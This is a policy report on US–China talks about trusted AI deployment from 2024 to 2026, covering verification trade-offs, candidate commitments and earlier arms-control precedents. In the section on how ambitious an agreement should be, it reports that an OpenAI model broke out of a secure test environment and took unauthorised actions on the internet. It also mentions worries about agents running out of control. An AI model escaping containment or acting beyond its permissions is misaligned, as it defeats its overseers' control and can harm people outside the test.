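# US–China cooperation on trusted AI deployment: what a minimal agreement could cover and how it could be checked

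## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The United States and China develop nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence, and since 2024 their governments have talked, with long gaps, about its risks. In September 2026 President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel through which each government can alert the other to a serious AI incident. The statements on AI that the two governments published afterwards go no further, and contain no promise about how either country will test, release or restrict a model. Apart from one sentence from 2024 about nuclear weapons, nearly everything more specific comes from interviews and talks given by officials, most of them American. These remarks are much more detailed than the written record but aren't binding, so anyone drafting an agreement has to keep the two separate.

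### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Newer models replace older ones in this category, so a clause that named today's models would be out of date within months.

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model gives good outputs. The trained model is essentially a file of these weights, and running it is called inference. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and can also train it further, for example so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall such an open-weight model once copies are out. Chinese companies are prominent among these developers. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), developers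 around the world increasingly build on Chinese open models, which perform well and cost little or nothing.

Deployment means putting a trained model to use. Public release is the familiar case, but a company may also sell access to selected customers, or a developer or government may use the model internally. Internal use is easy to overlook when drafting an agreement, and a ministry may already be using a model that no outsider has seen.

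An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models together with their developers. China's lead AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Verification, by contrast, means gathering evidence that the other government is keeping a commitment, and a model's test results may be only one part of that evidence.

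"Trusted deployment" has no settled legal meaning. Here it means deployment with safeguards, and evidence for them, that another government has reason to rely on. If an American company announces that its new model will refuse to help with attacks on power grids, Beijing has no particular reason to believe the claim. A test method that Chinese engineers could rerun, or a record of prompt warnings when something went wrong, would give Beijing a reason.

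A minimal agreement is a narrow commitment on a few shared risks, such as a promise to warn the other government about an incident. It does not cap either side's AI capabilities, so it would not include a limit on the size of models. Many of the candidate commitments are what diplomats call confidence-building measures, steps such as notification or information exchange that reduce the risk of misreading the other side without limiting weapons or capabilities.

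### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first government-to-government talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, following an understanding that Xi and President Joe Biden had reached in San Francisco the year before. They produced no joint statement or common project. In separate accounts, the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive".

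According to Geopolitechs, in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, with support from the CAC and the ministries that handle technical AI policy. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI sector, including export controls on chips. Geopolitechs interprets the makeup of the Chinese delegation as a sign that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to stabilize the overall relationship, much as it had used earlier climate talks.

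That mismatch explains why the Geneva talks produced little, but it does not by itself explain why there was no second round, since both governments had signalled that they wanted to continue. Fudan University dates the standstill from early 2025, when the second Trump administration took office and the next round never reached the agenda. The change of government cannot be the whole reason either, because eight months had already passed by then without a second session.

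One written result followed in 2024. When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, the White House announced that both sides had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva talks with producing this statement. The talks did come first, but that proves little about whether they led to it. The statement is a single sentence that covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, not AI in early-warning systems or conventional forces. It does not define human control or use the word AI, so the connection to AI comes from the context.

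### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in response to a reporter's question that the two presidents had held constructive discussions on AI and agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments. He gave no agenda, date or list of participants. The White House had not yet made a formal announcement.

The American account came from television interviews. Asked on Fox News whether there would be guardrails, Trump replied "That could be", then added that they were hard to agree on while the two countries were competing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who became the main American voice on the subject, was more definite. Speaking to CNBC, he promised "a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminal gangs and terrorists. He also linked the talks to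 a recent jump in the power of American models, naming Anthropic's Mythos, and argued that Washington was in a position to talk because it was ahead.

Estimates of the American lead differ. Bessent described the Chinese as "substantially behind us", while Fudan University cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the gap between the best American and best Chinese models at 2.7 percent in March 2026 on Arena, a model ranking. The same index put private American investment in AI at roughly 23 times China's. The March benchmark gap is weak evidence about models released since, but the disagreement matters for negotiation because a government that believes its lead is large will see less need to bargain for restraint than one that believes its rival is close behind.

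Bessent's protocol and Guo's dialogue may not be the same thing. Bessent described a measure against the spread of dangerous tools, while Guo spoke of developing and governing AI for the benefit of humanity, which could cover almost any topic. Before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had urged the two countries to "check brakes before setting off", which aisafetychina took as a hint that Beijing would discuss safety questions beyond non-state actors. Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks. China did not confirm that timetable, and the first AI talks that its Commerce Ministry later counted took place four months after the summit.

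China announced an agreement to start talks with the United States on AI. Some aggregator sites describe a US–China AI pact signed in May 2026, but the official statements do not support this.

### Washington, September 2026

The AI talks, which security and foreign-policy staffs had led in 2024, resumed through the trade channel, under officials who also negotiate tariffs. On 20 September the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report carried by China Daily, has only one sentence on AI, after the economic business. Four days later China's Commerce Ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

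In a CNBC interview reported by Now Finance in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, Bessent spoke of a formal dialogue that would include an emergency hotline. He also spoke of protocols to give the two sides a common understanding of the main dangers, such as AI agents running out of control and non-state actors in cyberspace. He said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months.

Trump, meanwhile, was playing down the prospect of new rules. On 24 September, with Xi in Washington for a state visit, Trump said AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) reports that he said China held the same position, and that the American guardrail was the Justice Department. Xi told Trump the same day that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and together guard against malicious use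 of the technology. Xi's remarks are compatible with opposing new regulation, but they do not express a wish to leave everything as it was.

The two governments published the written result as separate statements. The White House released its version late on 25 September as a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese State Council issued an English text the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the AI passages of both. The passages are a few lines long and nearly parallel.

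| | White House text | Chinese State Council text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
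| Channel | Agreement to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreement to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The difference over "established" may only reflect drafting or translation, so it would be unwise to infer much from it. The difference over the date could matter a little, because a meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese wording.

The main difference between the American and Chinese texts is what they call the technology. The Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" to "AI", and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House as saying that both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese government then published a text without it. Most specialists use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human. A reader who didn't know the administration's usage could conclude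 that the incident channel covers only such systems, which would exclude every incident so far. A later agreement would need one line stating that the two terms refer to the same technology. This report calls the forum the SI Dialogue and its subject AI.

Both passages leave out most of what a working arrangement requires. Neither defines an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that at the talks before the summit the American side had proposed alerts for incidents that count as threats to national security, but the published wording omits this rough threshold. Press reports describe the dialogue as regular, but the texts provide for only one further exchange and set no frequency after it. The texts also do not name the agencies in charge.

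Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" of AI. China has long argued that the United Nations should be at the centre of AI governance, so a text that both countries can sign will probably have to be bilateral and leave out any mention of institutions.

The two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* channel (2026). The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, although an AI failure that looked like an attack could involve both.

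### November 2026: the speech in New York and the meeting in Shenzhen

Treasury Secretary Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command of the technology, and repeated that they had agreed on a direct line for alerts about serious incidents. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, also includes his warning that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

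These remarks are in writing, but they are one government's forecast. "Expect to exchange" is weaker than "agreed to exchange", and Bessent used "agreed" only for the alert channel, the one item that both September texts support. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the dialogue lists neither pre-release testing nor human control. Ambassador Xie spoke at the same dinner. According to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), from the Chinese news site iFeng, he called for cooperation as the main theme of the relationship and for careful handling of differences, which commits Beijing to nothing on models.

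The state-run China Daily answered Bessent in an editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026). It welcomed dialogue as a way to control risk but accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China. Chinese diplomats had made the same complaint in Geneva two and a half years earlier.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit and three days after Washington announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The opening remarks reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) covered the state of the relationship, farm trade, oil shipments and Iran. The only account of what the leaders agreed on AI came from the Americans afterwards.

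Trump told NBC that both leaders had a strong interest in AI and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". They had not discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), an aggregator's summary of the interview, presents this as an agreement in its headline, but Trump's quoted words describe a shared opinion. Trump also said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation meant to control the technology.

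Bessent made a larger claim on 20 November, again on CNBC, saying the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. If Beijing confirms it, this would extend the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to military force in general. Bessent is the only source for the claim in the Reuters report that AsiaOne published as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also described the agreement in two ways in the same interview, first as covering "any military decisions" and then as covering only the launch of a "major military operation". The second commitment would be much narrower, and the interview doesn't make clear which one Xi is supposed to have accepted.

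### The November exchange and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the SI Dialogue held its November exchange. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no separate date. A week later, after the leaders had left Shenzhen, no report of a session had appeared, and a Caixin commentary, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still carried a caption listing the next session for November. The caption may repeat the September text, so it is weak evidence that the meeting was still to come.

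Another possibility is that Washington counts conversations around the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange. Both September statements refer to the "next" exchange, which implies an earlier one, probably the New York talks of 20 September, held as part of a trade negotiation. Bessent told CNBC that officials would take up AI risks again in Shenzhen, and he later presented the leaders' meeting there as a step in the dialogue. If Washington does count those conversations, the exchange took place without a published agenda or result. Until one of the governments clarifies this, it is safer to assume that the dialogue has a name and a stated purpose, but no public record of work done under that name.

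Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne lists two trade issues awaiting them, the final form of tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports in each direction and the future of a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027, but does not list AI. The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress on AI in Miami is more likely to come from the two presidents' own meeting than from the summit's joint declaration.

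## Choosing the scope: why a narrow agreement may be easier than arms control

The SI Dialogue has a stated purpose but no published agenda, so anyone drafting an agreement under it has to choose the topics. It is more practical to start from candidate promises and work out which would hold than to rank the dangers of AI and start with the worst. The worst dangers come from the most powerful systems, which each government most wants to have before the other does. Starting there would mean starting with the promises that Washington and Beijing are least likely to keep.

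### Three tests for a promise

One test for including a commitment is whether self-interest would lead each side to keep it anyway. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, points out that someone could misuse a powerful model to do catastrophic damage in any country, whichever country built it. Both governments therefore have their own reasons to keep such models away from criminals, and a promise to do so requires little trust. But a promise to do exactly what each side already does would add nothing, so the best candidates are things that both governments want but can't do well alone. For example, an American official who wanted to tell Beijing about a runaway AI agent would need to know whom to call, and the person who answered would need a way to know that the call was genuine.

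Another test is how much a government could gain by secretly breaking the agreement. Hiding an AI accident avoids embarrassment and perhaps conceals a weakness from its rival. The temptation to cheat is far greater under a limit on model size, because secretly training a larger model might bring an advantage in cyber operations, weapons design and industry.

The last test is exposure, meaning how much each side must reveal before the other can check the promise. *Dual Use Deception*, by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, describes two relevant features of a technology: how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy. Where the uses look alike, states need more monitoring to detect a violation. AI's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and the technology is deeply integrated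 into both sectors. The same data centre may train a shopping assistant and analyse satellite images for an army. That is a reason to write promises about particular uses and events instead of about AI as a whole. *AI and Arms Control*, an earlier paper from the Center for a New American Security, similarly argues that a ban on all military applications of AI is probably infeasible, but that states might prohibit or regulate specific ones.

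The table applies the tests to four promises that the two governments or their officials have at least mentioned, and to a cap on training, which a minimal agreement would exclude. The entries are judgements, and a negotiator with access to intelligence might change some of them.

| Candidate promise | Would each side do it anyway? | Gain from a secret breach | What checking would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
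| Warn the other government of a serious AI incident | Partly; each would rather receive warnings than give them | Small | Little, if the effects cross a border |
| Compare methods of testing models before release | Mostly | Small | Some hints about what the models can do |
| Keep dangerous models from criminals and terrorists | Yes for closed models, doubtful for open-weight ones | Moderate, where open release wins users abroad | The security practices of private companies |
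| Keep humans in charge of military decisions | Probably for nuclear weapons, less clearly for fast conventional ones | Possibly large in a war | Command systems, which armies guard closely |
| Cap the size of training runs | No, while each side hopes to lead | Very large | The work of data centres, some of it secret |

Neither government could verify a commitment to human control of military decisions without looking inside the other's command systems. This makes it a weaker candidate for a minimal agreement, even though it sounds modest and Bessent has described it as something the two presidents already agree on. It may still be worth including as a statement of policy, like the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, but the wording should not imply that either side could verify it.

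Even an exchange of test methods gives away some information. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials recommended the talks partly because they would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. That recommendation is public, so Chinese officials can see this motive. Singer would let the delegations compare ways of organising a "red team", a group that tries to make a model misbehave before release, but not explain how they get models to reveal sensitive data or specialist knowledge of biology.

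### Why inspection can defeat an agreement

The exposure test comes from a larger argument about why rivals so rarely limit their weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that arming is expensive and that two rivals could often negotiate the same settlement and save the money. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete, because a state that wanted to prove its honesty could let inspectors in, and with enough inspection neither side would need to trust the other.

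They answer that inspectors see too much. An inspector who visits a military base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base, and may learn about weapons the agreement permits. Saddam Hussein's Iraq obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and security offices largely because the visits could help the United States overthrow the regime.

In an agreement that depends on inspection, monitoring must therefore reveal enough that cheating would probably be caught, but not so much that the monitoring state does better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. If one government needs more openness than the other can safely allow, no deal is possible, even though both would prefer one to an arms race. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. In their model it is the decisive obstacle, because without it the two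 sides could always increase monitoring until cheating was no longer worthwhile, however large the temptation.

States escape the trade-off most easily when they can check a promise from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies and newspapers could count, but failed to limit aircraft and armies. The severity of the trade-off also depends on which other secrets an inspection could expose and on how closed the country is. A visit to a data centre would probably reveal more new information in China than in the United States, where the press and the companies publish a good deal, so identical inspections might not be equally damaging to the two governments.

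*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this reasoning to a deliberately demanding agreement, under which the two countries would declare every training run above a set size in advance and allow it to be monitored. To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what they are working on. That information would also show how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and which sites do national-security work. Better analysis does not remove the problem, because an AI system that can spot a hidden training run can also infer more from harmless-looking records.

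Daley expects these difficulties to make each other worse. A government that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand more certainty, which requires more intrusive access and renews the fear of espionage. A promise that needs only light checking is much less prone to this cycle.

### A worked illustration

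A small calculation shows how much the choice of promise matters. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes count. Let G be what a party gains from cheating, p the chance that the other side detects it, and L what the party loses if caught. The party complies when G is less than p × L, that is, when p is greater than G ÷ L. Suppose L is 60 in every case.

| Promise | Gain from cheating, G | Loss if caught, L | Chance of detection needed |
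|---|---|---|---|
| Capability cap | 50 | 60 | above 0.83 |
| Modest limit on capabilities | 20 | 60 | above 0.33 |
| Promise to send alerts | 3 | 60 | above 0.05 |

To deter cheating on the cap, the other government would have to catch more than five in six breaches, which would probably require inspectors or instruments inside data centres. To deter breaches of the alert promise, it would have to catch more than one in twenty, and foreign victims, journalists and ordinary intelligence work might expose that many without any inspections.

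Coe and Vaynman's formal condition has the same shape. In their model, a deal that relies on outside monitoring alone can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The right-hand side corresponds to G. A secret attempt to arm costs k and succeeds in any one period with probability λ. Success gives the state W instead of the V it would get if caught. On the left-hand side, S is the largest reward the deal can offer for compliance, and so the most a cheating state can lose. The state loses S if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons then become known, or if monitors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded, which they do with probability τ. The symbol δ discounts later payoffs.

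In this formula, Coe and Vaynman assume that a newly armed state will reveal its strength in order to bargain with it. That assumption fits AI poorly, because a government with a secret model that finds flaws in its rival's networks may prefer to say nothing for years. The rival would then no longer learn of the cheating when it succeeded, so monitoring would have to be better to make up for this.

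The simpler version with G, p and L leaves out more, and some of the omissions weaken the case for narrow promises. The most important is that it holds L fixed. Washington might answer a secret breach of a capability cap with sanctions, but neither government is likely to do so over one late telephone call. If the loss from hiding an incident is 6 instead of 60, the alert promise needs a detection chance above 0.5. If the loss is 3 or less, even certain detection does not deter. A drafter therefore has to attach a realistic penalty to a breach. The most natural one is that the other side stops sending its own warnings, which is a loss only if those warnings were useful.

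Coe and Vaynman also note that a deal becomes harder to sustain as false alarms become more common, because a party that may be punished anyway has less reason to comply. If q is the chance that the other side wrongly accuses a compliant party, the condition becomes G < (p − q) × L. With q at 0.2, the cap in the table would require a detection chance above 1.03, which is impossible, while the alert promise would require one above 0.25. False alarms are a serious difficulty for any cap because a large permitted training run and a large forbidden one may look much the same from outside.

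The calculation also ignores timing. As Daley observes, a system gives no warning if it detects a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model. The calculation treats each government as a single actor deciding whether to cheat, but in practice a company may hide an accident from its own regulator, and its government would then break the agreement without knowing it. A heavier penalty on the government would not help much unless domestic law required the company to report accidents.

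Finally, G depends on what leaders believe about the race. Daley thinks reciprocal warning is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to turn into a lasting monopoly. A government that does expect this, and thinks it is ahead, has little reason to give warnings that help its rival catch up. Bessent has argued that Washington is able to hold talks because it leads. The same belief could make Washington reluctant to reveal much in those talks.

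### How ambitious should the agreement be?

Few participants in this debate object to the two governments talking. They disagree about whether the talks should produce promises, and whether any promises should cover what AI systems can do.

The most cautious proposals require no bargaining. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel", under which each country reduces risks for its own security, whatever the other does, and any binding agreements would be a bonus. Talks would help both countries build safer systems and let each see what precautions the other takes. Without that knowledge, leaders on both sides will assume that their rival has dropped all precautions to win. Sheehan would share a technique that made models 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, even with an adversary.

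This approach passes the three tests almost by design, since it includes only what each side wants to do anyway. It is weakest on precautions that would put a company or country at a competitive disadvantage. A company might accept an extra month of testing before release if its foreign rivals did the same, but under parallel action neither government can promise that. Sheehan concedes that the approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

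MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, adopt Sheehan's idea and define its scope more precisely. They want technical experts to meet regularly about a short list of risks. Neither side would make concessions, and the two would not attempt a treaty or even shared norms. Limits on releases might follow a long period of building confidence. Their model for anything more is the Lima statement, in which each president affirmed a policy that his country favoured for its own reasons.

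MacCarthy and Schonander also suggest, however, that the two sides might commit to contacting each other between meetings when something urgent happens. That is very close to a promise to send alerts, and it would need the same groundwork, because officials would have to agree on what counts as urgent and who answers. An exchange without negotiation is therefore closer to a minimal agreement than it first appears. MacCarthy and Schonander mainly oppose trading one side's restraint for the other's.

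They quote two people who want more. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the dialogue could set up a crisis mechanism and agree on red lines covering cyberattacks and biological threats that involve AI, military systems that escalate a conflict on their own, the theft of models, and the use of AI by third parties such as terrorists. These proposals would work better as separate options than as a single package. A way of communicating in a crisis does well on all three tests, and both governments already want to stop terrorists from using AI to make a pathogen. A red line against stealing models does less well, because a successful theft would be very valuable and the thief would try hard to hide it.

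Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, aims higher, for safety agreements that would probably place some constraints on China's AI development and modest constraints on American capabilities. The middle row of the calculation gives some support for keeping the constraints modest. Coe and Vaynman likewise argue that a loose limit needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a small breach changes the balance less. But even a modest limit on capabilities raises the problem of exposure. McGuire also wants tighter export controls while the safety talks continue, and Beijing may find it hard to tell a safety limit on Chinese AI from another attempt to hold China back.

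Writing days after the September summit, Prescott (2026) complains in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that the governments have done too little of anything, and accuses both leaders and the industry of choosing ceremony over action. In the same week, OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models after one of them broke out of a secure test environment and took unauthorised actions on the internet. Prescott nonetheless accepts that some understanding between the two countries, even in parallel, could reduce the risk. The complaint is therefore more against an empty agreement than a narrow one. It still applies, because neither Bessent's speech in November nor the Shenzhen meeting produced a joint text on what either government will do.

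Supporters of a slowdown worry about a different danger, that developers may lose control of a system more capable than any human. A hotline for reporting this afterwards would be of little use. The strongest proposal is an international halt, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A milder one, often called "pacing the frontier", is to deliberately slow the development of the most advanced models. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* urged the two governments to discuss this in their September talks, along with ways to define urgent safety concerns and share research.

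Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September that America's ability to slow down depends on how far its companies are ahead of China's. A slowdown that bound both countries would remove that constraint.

A binding halt looks like the worst option on the three tests, because a secret breach could win the whole race and verification would require access to the most sensitive sites. But this assumes that the winner would benefit. A government convinced that it could not control the system it was racing to build would gain nothing by building it in secret, so a halt would be in its own interest. Each government would still have to worry that the other was less convinced. Supporters of a halt and supporters of narrow deals therefore disagree mainly about how dangerous the technology is and whether both governments will be convinced of the danger in time. Better monitoring cannot settle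 that disagreement. Daley argues that, for agreements in general, verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists.

Neither government currently acts as if it held that belief, though their language has begun to change. Trump told the United Nations in September that fears about AI safety were like other "hoaxes", then said after Shenzhen that he and Xi would do "joint guardrails". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports the guardrails remark and an article published a few days earlier in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. The article warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. It did not call for slowing down, and it may reflect the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

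### Chinese views of the same choice

China's Foreign Ministry called Amodei's essay fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War script". The essay had combined its proposal for a slowdown with demands for tighter chip controls and criticism of the Communist Party. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang and Sheehan, 2026) finds that the official attacks dealt mostly with how Amodei described China and only lightly with the pace of AI development.

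Zhuang and Sheehan found that Chinese technologists and policy specialists were more often sceptical of a slowdown than opposed to it. Many doubted the motives of those calling for one, and others doubted that it could work. Some influential members of the policy community said in conversation that they were increasingly worried about the risks of frontier models and interested in pacing as one response. Private conversations are weak evidence of what Beijing would sign, but they suggest that the public statements do not reflect the full range of Chinese opinion.

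*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the Global Times, cites Chinese experts who believe that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate share the aim of containing China. These experts prefer wider coordination among major economies and open, inclusive governance. Arms-control precedents may not reassure a Chinese audience either. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts a conversation in which the writer reminded a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had slowly built up nuclear coordination after the Cuban missile crisis. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

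China's progress gives it another reason to refuse limits. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) reports that the best American model's lead on one widely used ranking fell from more than 1,300 points in May 2023 to 39 in March 2026. A country catching up at that rate would see a freeze as keeping it in second place. China has also launched its own World AI Cooperation Organization, so it does not need US approval to take part in AI governance.

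Chinese officials might also want a wider agenda than American officials have in mind. People's Daily's *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026) presents joint work on AI development and governance as a way to carry out the two presidents' consensus. American officials could see cooperation on development as helping a competitor.

All this favours commitments that impose the same duties on both sides and do not single out Chinese practice. Such commitments are hard to design for open-weight models. Nearly all of China's leading models are open, so a ban on releasing weights would formally bind both countries but mainly affect Chinese companies. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see such pressure as an attempt to restrain its competitiveness in the name of safety. They propose that the two sides instead work on making open models more secure, a technical problem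 neither has solved.

### Is an easy agreement worth having?

If governments keep a promise because it requires almost nothing of them, their compliance is not evidence that the promise reduced any risk. An easy agreement could even do harm. Officials could cite it to argue against stronger measures, and companies or military planners might become less careful, believing the two governments had the problem under control. This is a realistic worry while Trump talks of minimum guardrails with China and opposes strong regulation at home.

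A promise can be easy to keep and still change what happens. Two governments may both want to prevent an AI accident from looking like an attack and still fail, because they have no common definition of an incident and no official on duty to take the call. Agreeing on those details would be easy because it gives neither government an advantage over the other, and it would help both when an incident occurred.

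An agreement can also be useful without stopping a rivalry. Coe and Vaynman point out that the naval treaties reduced spending on large warships for more than a decade while other arming continued. The treaties did not prevent an arms race or a world war, so the example supports only a claim of partial benefit. For someone who thinks uncontrollable AI is only a year or two away, a partial benefit may not justify the time spent negotiating, and better drafting cannot resolve that objection.

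False reassurance is easier to deal with in the text of the agreement. The agreement can list what it does not cover, beginning with the development of more capable models. It can also state that silence on the incident channel is not evidence that nothing has happened, since a company may have hidden an accident or an official may have decided not to call. At each session of the SI Dialogue, the two delegations could report what their governments had done only because of the agreement. If neither can name anything after a year, the critics will have been right about that agreement, and the governments should rewrite it or let it lapse.

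## What earlier narrow agreements achieved

Rival governments have made narrow agreements for more than fifty years. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the SI Dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures and notes that neither includes enforcement or verification. Two earlier US–Soviet measures have outlived the Soviet Union, but American efforts to repeat them with China have gone much worse. The 2015 US–China pledge on commercial hacking, probably the closest parallel to an AI agreement, left an unresolved dispute over compliance.

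| Agreement | Promise | Who ran it | How a breach would show | Political shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, 1972 | Rules for ships and aircraft that meet on the high seas | The two navies | The other crew sees it | Still in force |
| US–Soviet launch notifications, 1988 | A day's notice of every long-range missile launch | Permanent centres in both capitals | Early-warning systems detect the launch | Still in force |
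| US–China arrangements on military encounters, 1998 and 2014 | Regular talks, later voluntary rules of behaviour | The two defence ministries | The other crew sees it | Beijing has repeatedly suspended the talks |
| US–China cyber pledge, 2015 | No state theft of business secrets for commercial gain | Police, justice and security ministries | Security firms and intelligence agencies trace the intrusion | Washington cited breaches in its case for tariffs in 2018 |

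### Rules for ships at sea, 1972

In the 1960s the Soviet Union built an ocean-going navy, and its ships began to harass American ones by disrupting exercises, shouldering vessels and shining lights at ships' bridges to blind the crews. The Americans did some of this too. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed during a dangerously low pass over the aircraft carrier USS *Essex* off Norway. According to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), the incident came close to starting a conflict. Washington had already proposed talks that March, and Moscow accepted in late 1970. Naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions to settle the agreement's text. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to the practical nature of the discussion.

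The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972, usually called INCSEA, regulated how the US and Soviet navies behaved without limiting their size or weapons. Its main rules, as listed by the Federation of American Scientists, required ships to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and keep a safe distance when watching each other. Ships could not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects toward them or shine lights on their bridges, and pilots could not perform aerobatics over them. Each side had to give three to five days' notice of any planned activity that might endanger ships or aircraft. The two sides exchanged information about incidents through the naval attachés in their capitals, and delegations met every year to review how the agreement was working.

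No inspectors were needed to detect a breach, because the crew of the other ship saw it happen. Neither side had to give up secrets in the reviews. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler 2016) recounts that before the first review, in 1973, the head of the American delegation, Vice Admiral J.P. Weinel, told its members to "take no interest whatsoever in any kinds of secrets". That review led to a protocol in which each side promised not to simulate attacks on the other's non-military ships.

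Winkler writes that incidents "dropped off substantially" in the agreement's first decade, and in 1985 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said they were far less frequent than before the agreement. Neither statement includes yearly figures, and both come from American sources. McKinney (2019), in a review of Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea*, accepts that incidents became fewer and less severe, but objects that the book uses virtually no Russian sources. The agreement began during a general thaw between the two countries, which would probably have reduced the harassment somewhat anyway.

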